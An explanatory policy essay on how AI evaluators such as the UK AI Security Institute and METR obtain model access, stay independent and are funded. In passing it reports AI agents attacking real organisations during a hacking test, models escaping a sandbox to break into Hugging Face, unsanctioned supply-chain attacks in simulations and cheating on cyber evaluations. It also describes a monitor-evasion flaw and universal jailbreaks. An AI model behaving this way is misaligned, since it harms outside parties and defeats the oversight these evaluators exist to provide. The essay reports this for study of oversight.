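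No British law sets a minimum period for testing, and a hurried test can make a model look weaker than it is. AISI found that an AI agent solved harder tasks when it was allowed to use more computing power. An institute with three days and a small computing budget could therefore truthfully report that a model had failed a task it would have completed in three weeks.

Both institutes publish reports under their own names, but neither can block a release. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says AISI's findings help companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions". The company therefore makes the final decision. In late 2024, the two institutes published joint reports on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1 after both models were on sale.

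The institutes also have their own reasons to keep some results private. A full account of how to defeat a safeguard would help criminals, and AISI argues that state testers are useful partly because they can draw on national security information. When AISI publishes nothing about a model, an outsider cannot tell whether it is protecting a secret or sparing a developer, or whether it found nothing of interest.

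### June 2026: the export order

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asks AI companies to share previews of powerful new models with the government before releasing them, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The order called for a voluntary framework under which the government would get access up to 30 days before release.

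Ten days later the Commerce Department invoked export controls and ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The British government, then led by Keir Starmer, spent the weekend lobbying the White House for an exemption. A source close to Trump told the *Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of one (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*). The models returned on 1 July.

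A better relationship between AISI and Anthropic could not have prevented Britain's exclusion, because the company had not chosen it. A developer can keep a promise of access only if its own government allows it.

An accident at AISI involving Mythos 5 shows that the institute had the model by August at the latest. During a hacking test, AISI gave AI agents internet access so that they would have the tools a real attacker has. In a few runs, the agents took sustained action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident and paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after tightening controls on internet access and adding live monitoring, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

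### September 2026: Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

In early September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. The decision raised fears in Britain that the US government would become the only one to review the most advanced models (Ruberry, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, 9 September 2026). Anthropic said in its announcement that only a set of American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners in the US and abroad.

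On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, *Politico* reported that the White House had asked the companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, interpreted the request as covering the models launched that week. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director.

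A senior American official told *Politico* that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official also gave a simpler reason: "Because they're American companies". The security argument supports giving the US a head start, since a model that is good at hacking can find holes in American networks that officials would want to close first. It is a weaker argument for making Britain wait for an unspecified time, because AISI was asking to test the models, not to release them, and the two governments had agreed in 2024 to share access.

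Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. AISI's other publications show that it kept working with the models it already had.

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, treated the reversal as a softer American stance on international safety work. In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) wrote that it was good news for the British government, which was preparing to call for international regulation of AI.

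Much of this story depends on anonymous officials:

| Claim | Who made it | How firm is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Washington refused Britain an exemption in June | A source close to Trump, to the *Telegraph* | One anonymous source |
| Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without AISI testing | Anthropic limited the model to American organisations, and AISI's director acknowledged the lack of access | Confirmed by both sides |
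| The White House asked both companies to hold models back | A person familiar with the matter and a senior US official, to *Politico* | An unnamed British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, but neither company did |
| Anthropic went along with the request | *Politico*, which said the company appeared to have agreed so far | Anthropic declined to comment |
| OpenAI went along with the request | Nobody directly | OpenAI declined to comment |
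| Washington reversed its decision | The *Telegraph* | Trump's representatives and both companies did not immediately respond to Reuters |

Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), another Reuters story, describes *Politico*'s two sources. It is unclear whether Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1 because officials had already asked it to or because it expected them to object. News of its decision came two weeks before news of the request.

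Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI regained access after 17 days, which is the time between the *Politico* and *Telegraph* reports. The gap for Mythos 5.1 began earlier. If AISI received that model on the day of the *Telegraph* report, it had waited at least 32 days, counting from Ruberry's article. Even 17 days is a long time in pre-deployment testing. If a developer allowed 30 days between finishing a model and releasing it, a 17-day block would take up more than half that time.

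### Is the American framework a licence?

The US government spent the summer turning the June order into a procedure. By early July it was negotiating with companies over voluntary standards for releasing advanced models (Stan, 2026, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*, citing the *Financial Times*). On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tests cover only whether a model can help carry out cyber-attacks. A company could therefore complete the process without any official checking whether its model helps people build biological weapons. CAISSI covers biological and chemical risks under its separate agreements with developers.

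The White House did not publish the framework or disclose what the tests would measure or when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The document was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about it, *The Information* reported.

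Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the arrangement works as a licence in practice, although the June order disclaims any licensing requirement. The government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models within days of the order, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A company thinking of refusing a "voluntary" test must consider what officials could do to its model afterwards.

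The argument is persuasive about the government's leverage, but less so about the procedure. A company that applies for a licence can normally read the criteria, expect an answer by a set date and appeal a refusal. Nobody outside the process can tell whether AI developers have any of these protections. If the framework is a licence, the public cannot inspect it, and officials can apply it more strictly to a company they dislike.

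This pressure nevertheless gives American testers leverage that AISI lacks. Both depend on voluntary agreements, but a developer that refuses to cooperate risks an export order from the US government and only bad publicity in the UK.

The American approach may be becoming more formal. Trump's AI task force announced on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, although Trump had repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety rules.

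### Two ways to lose the next model

A developer can stop sending models to AISI, or its government can stop it from doing so. AISI therefore has a reason to avoid offending both the company and the White House.

The second danger, a block by Washington, could mean losing more tests. In the earlier example, criticising a developer involved in four of ten planned tests led to an expected loss of 0.8 of a test. Suppose instead that nine of the ten tests involve American models and that a publication raises the chance of a block by the same 20 percentage points. The expected loss is then 1.8 tests, because one decision in Washington would stop the supply from every American company. The added chance of a block may well be smaller than that of one annoyed company withdrawing, but in this example it would have to be less than half as large for the company to be the greater worry.

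A developer mainly dislikes bad news about its own model, but the US government could also object to a British finding because it strengthens the case for regulating American companies. The official tasks of CAISI, AISI's testing partner in Washington, include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", according to NIST. AISI is part of a government that was preparing to call for regulation, so CAISI has instructions to resist some of what British ministers want.

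An institute that needs access to a company's next model therefore has a reason to be careful about what it publishes on the last one. Without falsifying anything, it could wait until the company had fixed a fault, describe a failure in drier language or leave the model's name out of the headline.

### Has AISI been more cautious?

There is no direct evidence that AISI has softened or delayed a finding to protect its access, and its recent publications suggest that it does not simply withhold criticism. AISI published a critical report on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, four days after news of the White House request, when it would have had reason to stay quiet if it were anxious to please. AISI found that in simulations the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install, more often than OpenAI's earlier models did.

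On 23 October, less than two weeks after the reported reversal, AISI published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted such an attack during the institute's own accident. This is weaker evidence of independence, because AISI had already disclosed the accident and needed to explain it, and silence would have damaged its reputation.

In July AISI had also reported that it found models cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability. That finding was equally awkward for every developer, which may have made it easier to publish.

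These examples show that AISI can publish bad news about companies it depends on. Outsiders can't tell whether it publishes all the bad news it finds, because they can't count the reports it shelved or toned down. Reynolds and Francis's study of auditors had a similar limit, but they had thousands of comparable companies to study, while AISI has tested a small number of models, each different from the last.

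The timing of another document looks more suspicious. The AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) on 12 October, the day after the *Telegraph* reported the American reversal. In it, AISI wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and proposed to contribute its expertise to an industry-wide effort whose results could later inform formal standards. A sceptic might think AISI took this position in exchange for renewed access.

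However, the British position was much the same before anyone had withdrawn a model. In October 2025, when a member of the House of Lords asked whether AISI would gain binding regulatory functions, the minister answered that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). AISI also linked its plans to a speech that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave at the United Nations on 22 September, before news of the White House request broke. So the statement is better evidence of a long-standing policy than of a new fear.

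A better test would use open-weight models, which AISI can download and examine without the developer's permission. It already evaluates some, including GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3. If AISI reported faults in these sooner or more bluntly than similar faults in closed models, dependence on access would be one explanation. All three come from Chinese companies, though, and a British agency might be harsher on Chinese models for political reasons. A researcher could avoid that problem by comparing AISI's reports on American models with reports on the same models by testers who bought access after release and had no special access to lose.

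### The case for asking

Defenders of voluntary access can argue that it is faster than legislation. AISI was testing unreleased models within about three months of its launch in November 2023. Parliament would have needed longer to define which models to cover, what developers must provide and how to protect their secrets, and some of those definitions would now be out of date.

They can also argue that a developer may trust a visiting researcher more than an inspector who could fine it, and so show the researcher more. AISI's experts in attacking AI systems work with Anthropic and OpenAI partly to inform governments and partly to help the companies strengthen their security, according to the AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. A company has reason to welcome that help, but it would probably be slower to hand over its internal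 monitors if every weakness could become evidence against it. The FAA's experience with Boeing supports part of this argument, because legal authority did not make Boeing candid about MCAS.

AISI also published an embarrassing account of its own accident and the changes it made afterwards. Because the accident harmed people outside the laboratory, it gives developers a legitimate reason to care who tests their models and how.

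Cavanaugh and Camilleri say AISI's pre-release tests found dozens of vulnerabilities. Their source is the annual report of the department that runs AISI, so the count comes from an interested party, and it doesn't show how serious the vulnerabilities were. AISI has nevertheless published some impressive work on finding vulnerabilities. In February 2026 it described an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks, even against the best-defended systems. Universal jailbreaks are prompts that get past a model's safeguards across many kinds of request.

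This is strong evidence that cooperation helps when the institute and the developer want the same thing. Companies do not want criminals to find holes in their safeguards, so everyone benefits when a friendly tester finds them first. The evidence is much weaker for findings that would stop a launch. If AISI concluded that a model was too dangerous to release and could not be fixed quickly, the company would have the strongest reason to withhold its next model from AISI. The number of jailbreaks AISI had helped to fix would then be of little use in predicting what either side would do.

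AISI could still learn a good deal if companies stopped supplying their models. It found that the leading open-weight models match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, a narrower gap than the six to ten months it measured for most of 2025. By testing only open models, it could track AI's hacking ability with a delay of about half a year. It could also pay to use closed models once they went on sale. But AISI would learn nothing from a new open model about the safeguards on an unreleased American one, and a warning half a year late would not help a company decide whether to launch.

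Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to rely less on early access by also helping to set standards for private British testing firms and deepening its research on subjects such as verifying what AI agents do. These are reasonable ways to keep a skilled institute busy. They would reduce the damage if AISI lost access, but they wouldn't make that loss less likely.

### Calls for a legal footing

Britain deliberately chose not to have a legal power over AI developers. By 2022 the government had told existing regulators to oversee the use of AI with a light touch and had avoided regulating the technology directly, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a paper on the history of British policy. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* sees merits in this approach but warns that many of those regulators lack the resources, powers and technical expertise they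 need. They also get involved too late to oversee a model before its release, since it has no users to protect until then.

Ministers have wavered. In November 2024 Kyle said that the government would legislate to make companies' voluntary commitments binding and give the institute independence from ministers. Two years later AISI still had no power to demand a model. Taylor (2026) wrote in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that by October 2026 AISI was on a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder.

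Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has made a similar call for the American institute, CAISI. Its statement, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed CAISI's focus on security and urged lawmakers to give it enough resources and authority. By granting that authority in law, Congress would ensure a supply of models and could also set public rules for what the testers receive and when. The White House framework is unpublished and so does not provide such public rules.

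A British right of access would achieve less than an American one, because it would bind the developers but not the US government. Parliament could fine a company that refused to share a model while selling its products in Britain, but it could not release an American company from a US export order. If the two governments made conflicting demands, a developer would probably obey the US government, which could stop it from selling its models anywhere outside the United States. Britain would therefore need an agreement with the US government as well as a statute. The 2024 agreement on joint testing provided for sharing access to models, but it did not prevent the request in September.

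## Private AI evaluators invited or paid by developers

Private organisations also test advanced AI models, often before release. Some are companies, such as the consultancy Accenture, and others are nonprofits, such as METR, which studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. None of them can compel a developer to cooperate, and developers can refuse them more easily than they can refuse a government institute such as AISI.

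They work under three kinds of arrangement:

| Arrangement | Who pays for the work? | What can the developer withdraw? |
|---|---|---|
| Paid contractor | The developer | The fee and the access |
| Donor-funded nonprofit with free access | Donors, though the developer may add computing credits | The access and the credits |
| Embedded assessor, with access much like an employee's | Whoever the contract names | Access to models, staff, documents and offices |

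These can overlap. METR lives on donations, uses free credits and has staff inside Anthropic.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR's donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and Britain's AISI. METR also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It has accepted no money from AI companies, and it turns down donations from employees of the leading ones. According to METR's *Updates*, it still raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

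METR takes no cash from developers, so it has no fees to lose by reporting an adverse finding. It does use "significant free tokens" from developers, who meter and charge for model use in tokens. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) treats a charity's grant as a resource the evaluator controls, since the donor cannot take it back at will during the funded period, but treats a company's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control.

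The credits are probably a smaller worry than access, because METR could pay for tokens itself. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models from March 2023 to September 2026. METR worked with a developer on 12 of them, always OpenAI, Anthropic or both, and OpenAI took part in nine. The other three, written without a developer's help, all covered Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. If a harsh report made OpenAI 20 percentage points more likely to end the relationship, as in the earlier hypothetical, METR could expect to lose 12% of the reports in a similar programme.

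*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites Accenture's partnership with Anthropic as an example of evaluation that a developer commissions and pays for, and warns that such payments can create conflicts of interest. Accenture is so large that losing one evaluation contract would hardly affect it, but it also has other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint group to help Accenture's clients adopt Claude. American regulators worried about the same combination when accounting firms sold consulting services to the companies they audited.

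It is hard to say how typical these arrangements are. Developers usually grant access to non-public information through individual contracts, and Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely sees the terms.

### FrontierMath

Developers also pay outsiders to build tests. Soon after releasing Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, Anthropic offered to fund third parties to design new benchmarks, as reported in Digital Trends' *Anthropic aims to fix one of the biggest problems in AI*. Such funding can cause problems, as a dispute over a benchmark funded by OpenAI soon showed.

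In November 2024, the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems. Most were unpublished so that AI models could not learn the answers in training. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch first disclosed OpenAI's support for the project that same day, in a revised version of its paper.

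In January 2025 it emerged that some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted in an online reply that Epoch should have been more open. Its contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding until around the time of the o3 announcement. OpenAI also had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train models on them.

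No evidence emerged that OpenAI broke that agreement. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public release of o3, which solved about 10% of the problems. The lower score does not prove cheating, because OpenAI had tested an earlier version of o3 on a different selection of problems and may have used more computing power.

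The developer's money bought early access to the answers and a period of silence about who had paid, and the dispute was more about these terms than about biased questions. FrontierMath measures ability, so a developer wants a high score. It would want a low score on a test for dangerous skills, and knowing the questions in advance could help it get one.

Epoch AI now publishes a list of large donations, *Funders*. It includes $70,000 for FrontierMath in March 2025 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that also gave $22.7 million in general support in October 2026. Such a list would not necessarily have revealed the arrangement with OpenAI, because a benchmark commissioned by a company is a purchase, not a donation.

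### The first assessors inside the companies

Outside testers have mostly queried models remotely. This can show what a model is able to do, but not how its developer uses and supervises it internally.

In March 2026 David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR (2026) wrote that the company gave him substantial access and made staff available to answer questions. He found several new vulnerabilities. In one, changing a single setting made Anthropic's systems misclassify an agent's activity and become much less likely to monitor it. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) cite this flaw in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* to argue for letting evaluators work inside AI companies, because METR thought it would be very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure.

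Anthropic received Rein's 26-page report, while some of his colleagues at METR got a redacted version. The public got a short account and had to trust METR's judgement, stated there, that none of the vulnerabilities severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

The second assessment followed an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off testing environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the models had behaved. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they gave a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

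OpenAI answered the investigators' questions about the data, and the investigators requested a fuller set of transcripts to fill gaps in what they had first received. But transcripts show only what a model did, and the investigators could not rerun the model with one condition changed to find out why.

In October METR published the results of a longer exercise, in which one employee from each organisation spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found more vulnerabilities. OpenAI had apparently kept cooperating with both organisations after they investigated the Hugging Face incident.

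### The terms announced in October and November

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman then made a similar promise.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three METR researchers, disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic's earlier terms let it veto their review or redact any part of it. They had seen only Anthropic's internal risk report from August. Anthropic redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor edits after its feedback but changed none of their conclusions. Even an unused veto can influence a review, because the reviewers know about it while they write.

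On 15 October, Anthropic announced employee-like access for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It gave six METR staff equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Most importantly, Anthropic gave up its veto over what METR publishes, as Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

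Anthropic presented its right to redact as narrow, but in practice the right covered any non-public information in METR's November report. METR may tell readers when Anthropic has redacted something and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Anthropic's other evaluators, including Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio, have less access and less freedom to publish than METR.

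Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR's ban on company money meets the financial part of this standard, but the operational part is harder to meet when evaluators work at the company's desks and use its computers and free tokens.

OpenAI announced its terms in mid-November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, after signing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Developers replace their models every few months, so a delayed report may describe a model that few people still use. The agreed scope may matter more, because assessors can point out that something was redacted, but a question outside the scope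 may never come up.

### METR's report on Anthropic's pace of research

METR's hardest test of embedded access so far was for a report on how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, roughly nine times the effort of Rein's visit in March. The staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse the data.

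METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores on that index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4 times.

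#### A gap between two versions of a risk report

The same day, METR published a document that was more awkward for Anthropic, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. The company was less sure in the private version, which METR had also read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two times, and that the company called a higher figure than two plausible. METR used the private figures to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

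The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for a doubling in the pace of progress. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but it thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and had not seen the unredacted report. From the public version, she concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that Anthropic had apparently crossed the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

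METR noticed how the two versions of the risk report differed, which only someone with both could have done, and Anthropic did not stop it from telling the public. This is good evidence that embedded access can produce criticism an outsider could not have made.

METR had also criticized Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR objected, among other things, to the small sample and wording of a staff survey. Five months later Anthropic announced that it had given METR more access, so a critical review does not automatically lead to punishment. By then, though, dropping METR would have been embarrassing, because Amodei had publicly promised to host evaluators and had named METR as an example.

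#### The missing evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a warning that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company told them it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

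Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since details of how to speed up AI research would help its rivals and, if faster progress is dangerous, could increase the danger. But the redactions also protect the company's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell which motive decided any particular cut. Outsiders also cannot check METR's reasoning, which is a bigger problem because much of the redacted evidence, according to METR, had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

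METR's earlier assessment of four developers, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, states that, except where noted otherwise, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions. Heavy redaction is therefore not inevitable, though that project was a pilot on a different subject, the risk from AI agents inside the companies.

The November report was also a weaker test of METR's independence than it might seem. An estimate that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before is alarming for safety, but it could also please investors, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. METR did not conclude that Anthropic should withdraw a model or stop training one. As with AISI, outsiders cannot see what METR may have toned down or left out.

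A second evaluator with the same access could examine the redacted evidence and report whether METR's conclusions followed from it. Surprise backchecks did this for pollution audits in Gujarat. The second evaluator would need to be independent of METR and have its own right to publish.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to relying on evaluators' private judgement at all. She argues that the science of how AI might escape human control is so immature that companies do not yet make standard claims an auditor could verify. A financial auditor can publish a short opinion because readers know which accounting rules the auditor applied. AI evaluators have no such settled rules, so their readers need to see more of the evidence. In November, those readers saw less than half of the best evidence.

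#### Is METR independent enough?

In September, before METR had published its findings, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. Gyges objected that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

The first complaint is serious, and METR's own disclosures support it. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Refusing company money does not remove these ties. An accountant with ties that close to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

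METR also has only 25 technical staff, according to its website, so a team of six takes up a good part of its capacity. METR now has an agreement with OpenAI too.

Gyges is right that METR's authority is revocable, and nothing METR has published since refutes this. But Gyges goes too far in concluding that METR cannot be a meaningful check. METR's reviewers caught Anthropic giving the public a more confident account than its private report supported, which is useful oversight even without the power to punish.

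### Why developers set limits

Developers have good reasons to limit what evaluators see and publish. Anthropic says that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. Attackers also target evaluators. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to publicly available models, and in the other they probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but someone who stole credentials with deeper access might be able to steal a model's weights or remove its safety controls.

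Charnock and colleagues argue that embedded assessors can be safer than remote ones, because the secrets stay on company machines in company offices. But embedding also adds to the risk to trade secrets, because assessors may overhear conversations or hear complaints that staff have never taken to their managers, and may later work for a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest limiting what assessors can take away and making them wait before joining a rival. They argue that with strong enough rules, an assessor could pose less of a threat than an ordinary employee who can leave for a competitor at once.

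Developers may also be cautious about inviting assessors because they fear that an assessor's notes will end up in a lawsuit. A court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. While assessments remain voluntary, only the companies that invite them take on this risk.

Cost is a weaker reason. A developer has to vet assessors, give them equipment and find engineers and lawyers to help them, but it already does most of this for new employees. Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators to bear more of the burden, since few organisations are qualified to do the work. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Preventing one such incident could save a developer more than an assessor's visit costs.

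These reasons justify keeping some details secret, but not letting developers suppress unfavourable conclusions. A developer can protect its training methods and still let an assessor publish a finding that its monitoring does not work.

### Terms that would protect an evaluator

Charnock and colleagues propose terms that would leave developers less room to interfere:

- **Access:** assessors see what employees who do similar risk assessments see. The developer grants further requests unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it must explain to the assessors.
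- **Timing:** the work is continuous, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes.
- **Publication:** assessors publish detailed reports at least every three months and keep editorial control. The developer can redact only narrowly defined sensitive information, and the assessors state whether the cuts are material to their conclusions.
- **Response:** a senior employee answers for the developer's reaction, serious concerns go to the board or a similar body, and the developer publishes a plan for acting on the recommendations.

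METR's arrangement with Anthropic already meets some of these terms, since METR controls its conclusions and can flag redactions. It fits less well with the narrow limit on cuts, because a company that may remove any non-public information can remove almost everything an embedded assessor learns.

Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses as a way to reassure nervous developers. These would let a company withdraw before an assessor publishes. They would be a mistake, because a company would have most reason to withdraw when the findings were worst, and it would in effect have its veto back. If developers insist on a right to leave, the contract should at least let the assessor publish what it has already found.

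The proposal also gives assessors no legal power to make a developer admit them, a power that resident inspectors and bank examiners have. Assessors could take a dispute to the board, and eventually to a government body.

### Who chooses the questions?

Kalkar and colleagues argue that whether a developer invites or hires an evaluator, the developer largely controls what the evaluator assesses, what the public sees and how people interpret the results. Better contract terms would not answer this objection. As embedded assessors become the normal model for outside evaluation, the field may come to serve a "narrow, developer-centered purpose".

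Some want evaluators to examine AI in the setting where people use it. The same model might draft emails in one office and screen job applicants in another, and only the second use may need an independent check. An assessor at the developer's headquarters is badly placed to judge whether an employer's screening tool treats applicants fairly. The employer usually lacks the developer's information, so it cannot judge this properly either.

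The proposal from Charnock and colleagues shows this narrowing. Assessments would cover at least three subjects: the monitoring of a developer's internal agents, the security controls on those agents, and the alignment of its models, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend. Charnock and colleagues chose these subjects because the risks are urgent and hard to study from outside, and they want later assessments to go further. But the resulting reports would be of little use to someone wrongly refused a job by an AI system.

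Developers are only partly responsible for this focus. METR was set up to study loss of control and has proposed its own questions for assessors to ask about alignment, control and the acceleration of research, and its donors fund this work. A developer could therefore narrow the agenda by inviting evaluators whose interests it finds acceptable, without dictating any questions. Kalkar and colleagues also have interests, since some of them work for organisations that could benefit from a broader market for evaluation, but that does not weaken their point about selection.

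Under one proposal, lawmakers would set the criteria for which systems need independent evaluation, using factors such as how severe and reversible the harm might be. Evaluators would then apply those criteria, and neither they nor the developers would decide which risks deserved attention.

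## Funding fixed by law

Lawmakers can also decide who pays for oversight and how much. When a statute makes every firm in an industry pay, no firm can punish an overseer by withholding payment. The American regulators of nuclear power and auditing are funded roughly this way, as is the European Union's supervisor of large online platforms. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau instead gets its money from the central bank, so it needs no fees from the lenders it supervises. All four have little to fear from a firm that dislikes their decisions, but their funding has not protected them from politicians.

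### How an apportioned levy works

An apportioned levy starts from what the overseer needs, not from what each firm will agree to pay. A legislature or another public body approves a budget, and a rule divides it among the firms by size:

*firm i's fee = approved budget × (size of firm i ÷ total size of all firms in the industry)*

The rule might measure size by revenue, market value or number of users. Whichever it uses, the fees add up to the budget.

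Suppose an overseer has a budget of £10 million. The largest firm makes up 15% of the industry and pays £1.5 million, and a smaller one makes up 5% and pays £500,000. After a damning inspection, the largest firm closes its business in the country. The other firms made up 85% of the old industry, so the smaller firm's share rises to 5/85, or 5.9%, and its next bill comes to about £588,000. Every remaining firm pays about 18% more, and the overseer still gets its £10 million. The loss falls on the departing firm's competitors. (If the firm leaves in the middle of a year without paying, the overseer needs a reserve to last until the next round of bills.)

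In general, when a firm with share *s* leaves, the others' bills rise by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). In a large industry hardly anyone would notice, but in a small one the rise is steep:

| Industry | Firm that leaves | Rise in the others' bills |
|---|---|---|
| 100 equal firms | Any one | 1% |
| Many firms, one with 15% | The largest | 18% |
| Four equal firms | Any one | 33% |
| Three equal firms | Any one | 50% |
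| Three firms, one with 60% | The largest | 150% |

A levy on only three or four firms can still raise the overseer's full budget, but it may be harder to sustain politically. If one of four equal firms left, the other three would each have to pay £3.3 million instead of £2.5 million, and they would ask the legislature to cut the overseer's budget. They would have a reason to lobby even if nobody left, because each saves 25p for every pound the legislature cuts, against 1p for a firm in an industry of a hundred. A handful of firms can also easily agree on a common position. The levy then starts to resemble the fees that drug companies negotiate with the FDA.

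This is a serious problem for oversight of the most advanced AI models because only a few companies build them. A legislature could widen the levy to companies that build products on those models, or promise public money to cover any shortfall.

The four bodies differ in who pays and in who decides the total:

| Overseer | Law | Who pays? | Who decides the total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act (2019) | Mostly reactor operators and other licensees | Congress, every year |
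| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002) | Listed companies and broker-dealers | The Securities and Exchange Commission |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Dodd-Frank Act (2010) | The Federal Reserve | The bureau's director, up to a cap in the Act |
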